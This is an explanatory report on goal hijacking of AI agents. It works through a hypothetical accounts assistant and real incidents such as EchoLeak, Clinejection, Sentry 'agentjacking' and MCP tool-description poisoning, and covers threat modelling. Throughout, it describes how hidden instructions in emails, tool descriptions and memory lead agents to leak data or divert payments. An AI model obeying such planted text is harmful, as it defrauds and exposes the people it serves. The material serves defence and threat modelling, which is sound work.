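# Modelling and Rating the Threat of Attackers Redirecting AI Agents

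## What AI agents are and what it means to redirect one

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out through tools, with limited human review. Companies have begun to use agents for work such as sorting customer queries, installing software updates and dealing with suppliers. To do this work, agents read text from many sources, including some written by outsiders. An attacker can sometimes use such text to divert an agent from its intended objective to one the attacker chose. This diversion is called goal hijacking.

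Most of the vocabulary for assessing goal hijacking comes from computer security and is decades old. The agent itself is the unfamiliar part.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. On its own, a model can draft a payment reminder but can't send it. The ability to act comes from the software around the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example, to pick a function and call it with particular inputs) and puts the result into the next prompt.

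A hypothetical accounts assistant at a company reads the company's supplier and invoice records and a mailbox that anyone outside the company can write to. It also sends email, changes suppliers' bank details, and keeps notes between sessions. A clerk approves each payment, but the assistant can change the records without approval.

The application's designer writes the assistant's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell it to answer suppliers' questions, keep the records current and report overdue invoices. The system prompt is one part of the context, which is all the text the model receives in a single call. The context also holds the clerk's request, any emails and records the assistant has fetched so far, and the results of earlier steps. The context is the model's only source of information about the current situation, so the model can't use a fact that is missing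 from it unless it learned that fact in training.

Tools are functions of ordinary software, such as "send an email" or "update a supplier record". To use one, the model writes a request that names the tool and supplies the inputs, and the surrounding program runs the tool with whatever permissions the company has given it. The model can therefore change the supplier database only through the program, which acts on the text the model wrote. Memory is what survives from one session to the next, here a file of notes that the program loads into a later context.

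Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The program combines the system prompt, the clerk's request and any saved notes, and sends them to the model. The model requests to open the mailbox, and the program opens it and adds the messages to the context. One supplier has asked when the company will pay an invoice, so the model requests that invoice's record. The program fetches the record and calls the model again. The model then writes a reply giving the due date and requests to send it, and the program sends it. This cycle of reading, planning and acting repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished.

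Nobody scripted that sequence beforehand. People give an agent an underspecified objective, and the agent works out the steps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom identify this freedom as the difference between agents and earlier language-model systems.

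The loop also lets a mistake spread further. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out that many failures of a standalone model stop at the text it generates, unless a person or another program acts on that text. With an agent, a bad input can shape a decision, the decision can trigger a tool, the tool can change something in the outside world, and the agent can later read that change back as fact. For example, if the accounts assistant writes a false statement into its notes on Monday, that statement is still part of its context on Thursday.

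### What it means to redirect one

Conventional software keeps its instructions apart from the data it works on. A properly written payroll program does not follow instructions typed into the surname field. Language models have no such separation and, as NIST puts it, combine the data channel and the instruction channel. The system prompt, the clerk's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as text in the same context, and the model has to infer from the text which parts to act on and which only to read. It usually infers correctly, but an attacker needs it to make only one mistake at a useful moment.

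Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example based on EchoLeak, a real exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction into an organisation. Later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the email's thread. The assistant reads the hidden instruction along with the rest of the thread, and goes from summarising it to sending earlier emails and attachments out of the organisation. The employee has not clicked on anything or asked for anything unusual.

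This kind of attack is hard to notice for two reasons. First, the agent may do the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's, in NIST's phrase. An employee who gets a good summary has little reason to check what else the assistant sent. Second, as Baek and colleagues stress, the agent's reasoning can stay coherent, with each step following sensibly from the last. Only the objective is wrong, and it may not appear anywhere that a person looks.

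Writers on the subject use several neighbouring terms, not always consistently, and the differences affect how an assessor describes a finding.

Prompt injection is input that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker talks to the model and indirect when the input sits in content that the model reads. The victims tend to differ too. NIST observes that a third party carries out an indirect injection and that the victim is often the person using the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of a direct attack, in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The accounts assistant is more exposed to indirect injection, because anyone can email it.

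Injection is a common means of goal hijacking, and some authorities do not distinguish the two. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, gives "indirect prompt injection" as another name for agent hijacking, while an earlier CAISI post makes hijacking one type of indirect injection. Baek and colleagues list them as separate threats, which is more useful for an assessment because injection describes how the attacker's words got in, while hijacking describes what happened to the agent's objective. Either can occur without the other. An injected instruction may only occupy the model with a slow background task or stop it from using its search tool, both of which are among NIST's examples. An attacker can also change an agent's goal without injection, by planting false information in its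 memory or tampering with what a tool returns.

Jailbreaking, by contrast, is when a user gets around the rules on what a model may produce. If the clerk coaxed the accounts assistant into writing the kind of abusive letter its designers had tried to prevent, that would be a jailbreak, and the assistant would still be working for the clerk. The techniques overlap, since an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside an injected email to make the model more likely to follow the instruction despite its training.

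Tool misuse is a common result of hijacking. Sotiropoulos describes it as an agent using valid tools to cause harm, often in a sequence where each step is within policy and the agent's permissions. This is awkward for defenders used to looking for break-ins, because a hijacked accounts assistant that changes a supplier's bank details is doing something the company set it up to do. OWASP (2025), an open community project on software security, lists hijacking and tool misuse separately among the ten main risks for agent applications.

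Agents built on many different models can be hijacked. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. The result shows that all 13 models were susceptible, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed against a particular company's assistant, because it pools the work of hundreds of people who were all trying hard to win.

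### Four things that could go wrong with the accounts assistant

In case A, a hostile email makes the assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, a change that nobody has to approve. Later, an $8,000 invoice from that supplier falls due. The clerk sees a real supplier, a real invoice and the right amount, and approves the payment. The clerk has done the job properly, but the money goes to the attacker.

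Human approval can also fail because the person trusts an assurance from the assistant, which isn't needed in case A. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker's false entry in an assistant's memory distorts the policy checks on a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment has passed the checks, and the worker trusts this and approves the fraudulent payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more serious attack similar to case A. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity. Security specialists call this the confused deputy pattern, in which someone with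 few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The accounts assistant in case A has narrower rights and cannot approve payments, but the company still loses $8,000. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the company was wrong to let the assistant change bank details, although a busy accounts department would understandably want it to.

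In case B, a hostile email makes the assistant send invoice records to an outsider. No money moves, and the company's records don't change. NIST describes a close parallel in which an attacker prompts a model built into an email program to forward certain messages to an inbox the attacker controls.

In Case C, the clerk asks for a summary of overdue invoices, and a hostile email makes the assistant understate one of the overdue sums. Only the summary is false, and anyone who opened the invoice record would see the correct figure. NIST lists arbitrarily incorrect summaries among the attacks that researchers have demonstrated using indirect injection.

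Case D has no attacker. A supplier sends an honest email about its account, and the assistant misreads it and changes the wrong record. Agents misinterpret what people mean, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a common risk.

Cases A and D might look identical to someone who checks only the supplier database, because in both the assistant used its own permissions to make a wrong entry. Case C involves an attacker but leaves the database unchanged. So neither the presence of an attacker nor the state of the database is enough on its own to decide which of the four cases are security failures.

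### The vocabulary of security risk

Security specialists commonly describe harm to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes its definitions of these properties from US law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information, integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

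Case B is a loss of confidentiality, and the altered bank details in case A are a loss of integrity. None of the four cases is a loss of availability, but an email that sent the assistant into a loop and left suppliers' messages unanswered would cause one. Baek and colleagues think agents need further properties besides these three. One they add is goal integrity, which an agent has when it pursues its authorised objective, within the authorised constraints, without adversarial redirection. On that view, the assistant in case A has lost goal integrity before it changes the supplier's record.

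NIST's *Cyber Threat* glossary entry defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation or individuals through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or the modification of data. NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, including weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. In case A, the threat is an outsider using email to divert a payment. The model's tendency to follow an instruction in an email is one vulnerability, and the lack of an approval step for changes to bank details is another.

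Severity is how bad a vulnerability is if someone exploits it, regardless of how likely that is in a given organisation. Likelihood is the chance that the harmful event happens in that organisation, and impact is the harm it does. Risk, according to NIST's *risk* entry, is typically a function of the adverse impacts that would arise and the likelihood of occurrence. NIST's guide to risk assessment uses four factors: threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat exploits a weakness.

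Severity and risk are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose two companies buy identical accounts assistants and set them up identically. Both have the same vulnerability, with the same severity. One company prints the mailbox address on its website and pays several hundred suppliers a month. The other has six suppliers and has never published the address. An attacker is far more likely to find and try the first company, so its risk is higher, unless the second is so small that losing $8,000 would leave it unable to pay its staff.

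## How an attacker redirects an agent

In case A, a stranger's email changes a supplier's bank details. The company never authorized strangers to do that, and its software has no bug in the usual sense. The attack works because of how a language model handles text.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

The model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produces its output by predicting the next token. The assistant's designers can put markers around the email to show that it is data, but the markers are also tokens. After training, the model usually treats the marked text as data, but nothing outside the model enforces this.

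In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, a well-known flaw in older software. Many websites store information in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A careless developer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, so the database never treats that text as a command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

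Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query because it has no separate way of processing commands. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. Developers can make such attacks harder by running a detector over incoming text, training the model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking the data more clearly. David C objects that these measures all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology doesn't have, so there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

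Some researchers are working on designs that could prove that forecast wrong. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use one model for the user's request and a second for untrusted content. The paper classes this approach as true prevention, though the approach requires redesigning the agent and limits what the agent can do in conversation.

Brodt and colleagues also object to the comparison with SQL injection, but their reason is that it makes prompt injection sound too mild. SQL injection mostly harms the database, and the same input has the same result every time. A prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access, and the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack won't work.

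### The confused deputy

David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase plays on the confused deputy pattern, which is older than language models.

Suppose a reporting program has permission to write to any file on a company's shared disk. An employee without permission to change the payroll file asks the program to save a report under that file's name. The program overwrites the payroll file because it checks its own permissions and not the employee's. A developer can fix this by making the program check the permissions of whoever made the request.

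The accounts assistant can't reliably do the same, because that would require identifying whose request it is carrying out. The model's request to update a supplier's record looks the same whether the clerk or an email prompted it. This is why David C thinks that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

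David C also suggests that designers picture the impact by imagining the attacker using the agent's tools directly. For the accounts assistant, that means asking how much harm a stranger could do if they could read invoice records, send email from the company's address and edit suppliers' bank details. The answer doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

### Case A from the email to the payment

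The attacker in case A needs the mailbox address and the name of one of the company's suppliers. The email can read like routine business correspondence, need not mention AI, and has no effect when it arrives.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides an agent's work into a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simpler agents skip some of these. When the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the assistant's first plan is sound. The program then fetches the messages, and the model reads them at the observation stage, with the attacker's text now in its context.

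The email then affects the model's next round of reasoning and planning. The plan still includes the replies to suppliers, but it also includes updating one supplier's record. The model's reasoning may even include a sensible justification for the update, such as that the record is out of date.

At the action-selection stage, the model writes a request that names the update tool and gives the supplier's name and the attacker's account number as inputs. The program confirms that the assistant has permission to use the tool but doesn't check where the account number came from. It makes the change and reports success, and the assistant goes back to answering the mail. At a reflection stage, the agent would review its own work and might notice the change. But if the same model does the review, its input still includes the attacker's email.

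The false record remains after the session ends and its context disappears. In every later session, the agent treats the new account number as the company's own data. Some weeks later, the $8,000 goes to the attacker, as does any other payment to that supplier until somebody notices. That may not happen until the supplier complains about not being paid. By then the email could be hard to find, and investigators may start with the payment, where nothing unusual happened.

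Case A is fairly typical in which part of the agent it targets. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks they surveyed targeted reasoning and action selection, and the fewest targeted reflection.

### Other forms of goal hijacking

The attacker in case A adds a secondary goal without changing the clerk's task. An attacker can also replace the goal, so that the assistant stops handling the mail and follows only the instructions in the email. This is easier to notice, since the suppliers get no replies, but it suits an attacker who needs only one action and doesn't mind being discovered afterwards.

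In gradual steering, the attacker spreads the attack over many turns, and no single message contains anything alarming. In *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, fatherlinux (2026) describes how a hostile server's responses can steer an agent step by step, with each step looking reasonable. A filter that examines messages one at a time is poorly suited to catching this, and so is a clerk who approves actions one at a time.

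In memory poisoning, the attacker plants text in the agent's long-term notes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work published in August 2026 by the security group Forcepoint X-Labs on how an agent can store hidden web text as a fact and trust it weeks later in unrelated tasks. If the accounts assistant had saved the attacker's account number in its notes as well as in the supplier's record, correcting the record would not have been enough, because the assistant could have read the note in a later session and changed the record back.

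An attacker can also redirect an agent through the descriptions of its tools. A model can only choose a tool if its context includes a description of what the tool does, and that description is text like any other. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a tool's supplier also writes its description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. The researchers gave an agent a harmless-looking tool that offered a random fact each day, alongside a genuine tool for sending WhatsApp messages. The random-fact tool later changed its own description, and the new text led the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker's number through the WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval of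 the random-fact tool would have made no difference. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Google's guidance for its Chrome browser now includes a similar warning about tools that agents trust.

Finally, an attack can spread between agents. Shahriar and colleagues cite work by Lee and Tiwari on a malicious prompt that copies itself from one connected agent to the next. In March 2024 another research team demonstrated Morris II, a worm that made email assistants put copies of the attacker's text into outgoing messages. Brodt and colleagues point out that one successful injection can compromise many systems this way. The accounts assistant could pass on such an attack, because it writes to suppliers all day and some of them may have assistants of their own. An attack can also spread without copying itself if one agent saves poisoned data to a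 shared database that another agent reads.

These forms often occur together. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats into those against an agent's reasoning and memory, those against its use of tools, and those that arise between agents. It stresses that an attack at one level can set off another at the next. In Case A, the attack starts with the assistant's reasoning and does its damage through a tool.

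### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages in an attack. Security specialists use kill chains for conventional hacking because defenders who miss an attacker at one stage may still stop them at a later one. Brodt and colleagues have drawn up a seven-stage kill chain for promptware, their term for text, images or audio that an attacker designs to make a language model behave like malicious software.

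| Stage | What happens | When an attack can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context through prompt injection | Never |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its rules, which is jailbreaking | When the attacker wants only things the model would do anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for files, tools and data within its reach | When the attacker has designed the attack for a known target |
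| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | When one session is enough |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | When the attacker can fix the orders in advance |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | When the first agent can do all that the attacker wants |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | Never, if the attack is to achieve anything |

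Some of these terms have different meanings in conventional hacking. "Privilege" normally refers to the rights of a user account, but here it refers to what a model will do. Reconnaissance usually happens before a break-in, when the attacker studies the target from outside. In promptware it happens afterwards, when the injected text instructs the model to explore the target.

Persistence has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the attacker's text lies in a document or an email, such as one in the accounts assistant's mailbox, and takes effect only when the agent happens to fetch it again. In the stronger form, the text sits in a memory that the program loads into every session, such as the assistant's notes. Command and control is the only stage that requires persistence, and it also requires an agent that reads from the internet. This stage is rare, and Brodt and colleagues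 found just two examples that worked through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in October 2024 and one against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026.

Case A can succeed with only two of the seven stages: the email gets into the context, and the assistant changes the record. Updating suppliers' details is part of the assistant's job, so the attacker needs no jailbreak. The false record lasts, but this isn't persistence in Brodt and colleagues' sense, because the record is the result of the attack, not the attacker's instructions. The email does contain those instructions, so if it stays in the mailbox, the assistant might fetch it again and repeat the change after someone has corrected the record.

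Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their breakdown by period shows 22 that reached four or more stages, although their abstract gives at least 21 and their introduction at least 15. None of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack went beyond five. Attacks have clearly become more elaborate, but many of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to test how far an attack can go. A thief who needs only two stages has no reason to use more. The number of stages is little guide to the harm, so an assessor shouldn't treat case A as minor just because it is short.

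The chain is meant as an aid to thinking, and attackers may combine stages or carry them out at the same time.

### Four real cases

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs found and that starts with an ordinary email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chat history. The researchers wrote an email that Copilot would retrieve for many different questions, and addressed its instructions to the human recipient so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections didn't recognise them. When an employee later asked Copilot something, Copilot picked sensitive information out of the company data it could access and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically,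 which sent the information to the attacker's server.

Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program to open files for it. This is the confused deputy problem again. The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, and Ravia knew of no setting that company administrators could have changed to prevent it. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, Information Security Buzz reports, and users didn't have to do anything.

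EchoLeak had all three conditions that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Case B has them too. Checking for these three conditions would miss Case A, because changing a bank account number requires hostile text and a tool that can edit records, but no private data and no way to send data out.

The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, had real victims. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the issues, or problem reports, posted on the project's public GitHub page. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone could start the agent by opening an issue, that the issue's title went into the agent's prompt, and that the agent had permission to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To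 Deploy an Agent*, the developers had not answered his last email, sent two days earlier, and they fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after the disclosure.

On 17 February, after the fix, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to an unknown attacker who combined the flaw Khan had found with older kinds of weakness in how the project stored and shared its credentials. The vulnerable agent was already gone, so the attacker had presumably taken the credential before the fix, and it still worked.

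Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours and stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the package contained no malicious code. This is true, but OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on, and nobody had agreed to install it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which isn't necessarily the number of machines. Removing the agent closed the attacker's way in, but the attacker still had access until Cline revoked the credential. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* adds that Cline moved to a publishing system without long-lived credentials.

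In June 2026 the security firm Tenet Security disclosed an attack on coding agents that it named agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a site's public key, which is visible in the site's code. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a false error report that appears to contain Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent reads the advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's rights. The attacker can then get passwords, access keys and the addresses of private code. Tenet found 2,388 organisations open to the attack, and more than 100 agents acted on its false reports in controlled tests.

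Tenet also told the agents to distrust anything that came from a tool, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating an error treats the planted fix as its own conclusion, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This explanation is hard to confirm, but the failure suggests that companies can't rely on a line in the system prompt to protect their agents.

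No one has fixed the underlying weakness. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and only added a filter for one piece of text. Sternberg has some sympathy for the company, because Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with the data and the agent's maker doesn't know the customer's business. In August Tenet announced what Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes as the next evolution of the same attack. The new version works through Cloudflare and Datadog, two other services that coding agents read data from.

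In the fourth case, the attacker triggers the agent's built-in tasks instead of feeding it hostile instructions. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check that the click is real. Another extension can fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar for the attacker, though the attacker can choose only from the nine tasks. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

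This is a classic confused deputy problem, and developers can fix it in the usual way, by having the assistant verify where a click came from. Several companies' products share the weakness. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five browser products, and that some of the demonstrations could access the user's files and sensors.

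## Drawing the threat model

The agents in the EchoLeak, Cline and Sentry attacks all read text from outsiders and held rights that those outsiders lacked. A company draws a threat model to find such combinations in its own agent before an attacker does. The threat model sets out what the company wants to protect, from whom, by which routes an attacker could reach it, and with what effect. For an agent, the work goes in this order:

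1. State the agent's intended objective and its limits.
2. List the assets, meaning whatever the company would mind losing.
3. List every source of text the model reads, and who can write to each.
4. List the tools, and the rights behind each one.
5. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or control passes between parties with different rights.
6. Describe the likely attackers.
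7. Trace each path from untrusted content to an action that matters.

### The objective, its limits and the assets

The accounts assistant's system prompt tells it to answer suppliers' questions, keep the records current and report overdue invoices. The objective is clear enough, but it sets almost no limit, because "keep the records current" doesn't specify whose information the assistant should trust. In case A, the assistant trusts a stranger's. A better statement is that the assistant may discuss a supplier's invoices only with that supplier, and may change a supplier's bank details only when that supplier has asked. Writing this down gives everyone the same test for whether the assistant has departed from its intended task, though it doesn't stop an attacker.

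Attackers can also raise a limit that looks precise. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a threat model for AP2, Google's protocol for letting AI agents make payments. In one attack, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent asks the user to approve the higher limit as headroom. The user agrees, and the merchant charges $80. The attack needs a flaw in the agent, whose consent check has come to accept a higher limit when the circumstances seem to justify it. But every signature in the transaction is valid, because AP2 protects the authorisation only after it is signed and doesn't protect the text that influenced it.

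The accounts assistant's obvious assets are the company's money, the supplier records and the invoices. The clerk's understanding of what the company owes and the company's ability to answer its suppliers are also assets. The easiest asset to overlook is the company's email address, which is valuable because suppliers will tend to believe a message that really comes from it.

For these early steps, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA-Sec, a method that grew out of safety engineering. The analyst starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. This suits agents because much of the risk comes from interactions between sound components, which checking each component separately doesn't reveal. STPA-Sec doesn't include a list of attacks on agents, so the analyst has to know those already.

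### Who can write what the model reads

Most threat modelling starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the processes, the data stores and the flows between them. Even a modest system's diagram can fill a page. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The diagram has ten processes, seven data stores and 27 flows.

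In a diagram of an agent, an arrow from the mailbox to the model shows that emails reach the model, but not who wrote them or that their text can act as instructions. The analyst has to add the writers separately.

| Text the model reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's designers |
| Clerk's request | The clerk, and the author of anything the clerk pastes in |
| Mailbox | Anyone |
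| Supplier records | Accounts staff and the assistant, so indirectly anyone who emails the assistant |
| Invoice records | Accounts staff, who copy descriptions of goods from suppliers' invoices |
| Saved notes | The assistant, so indirectly anyone who emails it |
| Tool descriptions and results | The program's developers, and the maker of any outside tool |

Untrusted content is any text or data that an outsider could have written or altered before the agent reads it. By that definition, everything the assistant reads except its system prompt is untrusted. The supplier records and the notes are stored on the company's own servers, but either could contain a sentence copied from a stranger's email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should consider how much to trust each data source. That helps only if the rating is based on who originally wrote the text,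 because an attacker's sentence is no safer after the assistant has copied it into its notes.

### Tools, boundaries and attackers

The assistant has five tools. It can open the mailbox, fetch any supplier or invoice record, send email to any address, change any field in a supplier's record, and save a note. The program runs all of them from a single account, so every request has the same rights, no matter whose words prompted it. Case B needs only the ability to fetch records, which looks harmless on its own, and to send email, so the analyst has to consider the tools in combination.

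Text crosses a trust boundary when it enters the context from the mailbox, the records or the notes. Control also crosses a trust boundary when the program acts on a request the model wrote, and when the clerk relies on a summary or approves a payment.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests three questions to ask at each boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and what component mediates between the two. In case A, the data is an account number, and the operation is writing it into a supplier's record. The program's permission check ignores the source of the number, so the model's judgement is the only real safeguard. The questions were designed for auditing source code, and the paper leaves failures of the model's judgement out of scope. An assessor of an agent has to include those failures, and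 should answer the third question with "the model's judgement" wherever it is the only safeguard.

Step 6 is to describe the attackers. Aviv and colleagues separate what an attacker can access from what the attacker knows. Access makes an attack possible, and knowledge makes it easier or more likely to work. The attacker in case A needs very little of either. A real supplier has more access, because staff copy its words into the invoice records. The clerk can give the assistant orders directly. The maker of an outside tool could write text that the model reads on every call, though the accounts assistant currently has no such tool.

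Aviv and colleagues simplify this step with two other rules. They assign intentions only to people and organisations, so they treat a hijacked agent as a place where an attack happens, never as an attacker. They also assume that whoever compromises a component gets all of its permissions.

### The paths through the accounts assistant

In the last step, the analyst traces each action that matters back to every source of text that could prompt it. For this assistant, those actions are changing a record, sending an email, saving a note and telling the clerk something the clerk will rely on. Many combinations of source and action are duplicates, with the same effect and the same safeguards, and removing the duplicates leaves eight paths.

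| Path | Attacker and way in | Steps | Effect | What stands in the way now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (case A) | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → change to supplier record → clerk approves payment | $8,000 goes to the attacker (integrity) | The clerk's approval, but the clerk doesn't see that the account has changed |
| 2 (case B) | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → fetch invoice records → send email | An outsider gets the records (confidentiality) | Only the model's judgement |
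| 3 (case C) | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → summary for the clerk | The clerk believes the company owes less than it does (integrity) | The clerk might open the invoice record |
| 4 | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → saved note → later session → change to supplier record | The false account returns after someone has corrected it (integrity) | The clerk's approval, as in path 1 |
| 5 | Supplier, through wording on an invoice | Invoice record → model → change to another supplier's record, or send email | As in path 1 or 2, with no hostile email to find afterwards | Staff might notice the wording as they copy it |
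| 6 | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → send email to suppliers | Suppliers get the attacker's text from the company's real address, and their own agents may act on it (integrity) | Only the model's judgement |
| 7 | Clerk, by direct request | Request → model → change to supplier record → same clerk approves payment | The clerk pays the clerk's own account (integrity) | Nothing |
| 8 | Stranger, by email | Mailbox → model → endless task | Suppliers' messages go unanswered (availability) | Any limit the program sets on the length of a task |

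In Path 7, which involves no hostile emails, the clerk who approves payments can have the assistant change the bank details. Accounts departments usually prevent one person from doing both, and this company may well have done so before it bought the assistant, which removes that separation.

Case D, the honest email that the assistant misreads, has no row because nobody in it is attacking.

The table follows advice from Baek and colleagues, who think that a list organised by one feature, such as attack type, hides how an attack gets from its entry point to its effect. They record the affected part of the system, the boundary crossed, the security property lost and the kind of agent design in which researchers have tested the attack. Their scheme leaves out the order of events, which the accounts assistant's table includes because a company that wants to interrupt path 4 needs to know that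 the note comes before the change.

### STRIDE, and whether goal hijacking has a place in it

STRIDE is a method from Microsoft for sorting threats into six kinds, whose initials make up the name. They are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). The analyst considers which of the six could happen at each point in the diagram.

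Several writers argue that STRIDE doesn't suit agents. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) argues that traditional frameworks don't effectively capture threats such as prompt injection, and adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it needs new categories, or new interpretations of the existing ones, to cover agents.

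Case A fits the old categories reasonably well. The attacker tampers with the model's input and so gets a supplier record edited without having the right to edit it, which is elevation of privilege. Zhang, Li and colleagues also class untrusted text that reaches a prompt or a memory as tampering. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) classes the hijacking of an agent's reasoning as tampering and unauthorised actions as elevation of privilege.

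Case A counts as tampering because the attack alters the instructions that the model acts on, which the attacker had no right to do. This stretches the word "tampering" a little, since the attacker wrote the email and had every right to send it, and the email arrived unaltered.

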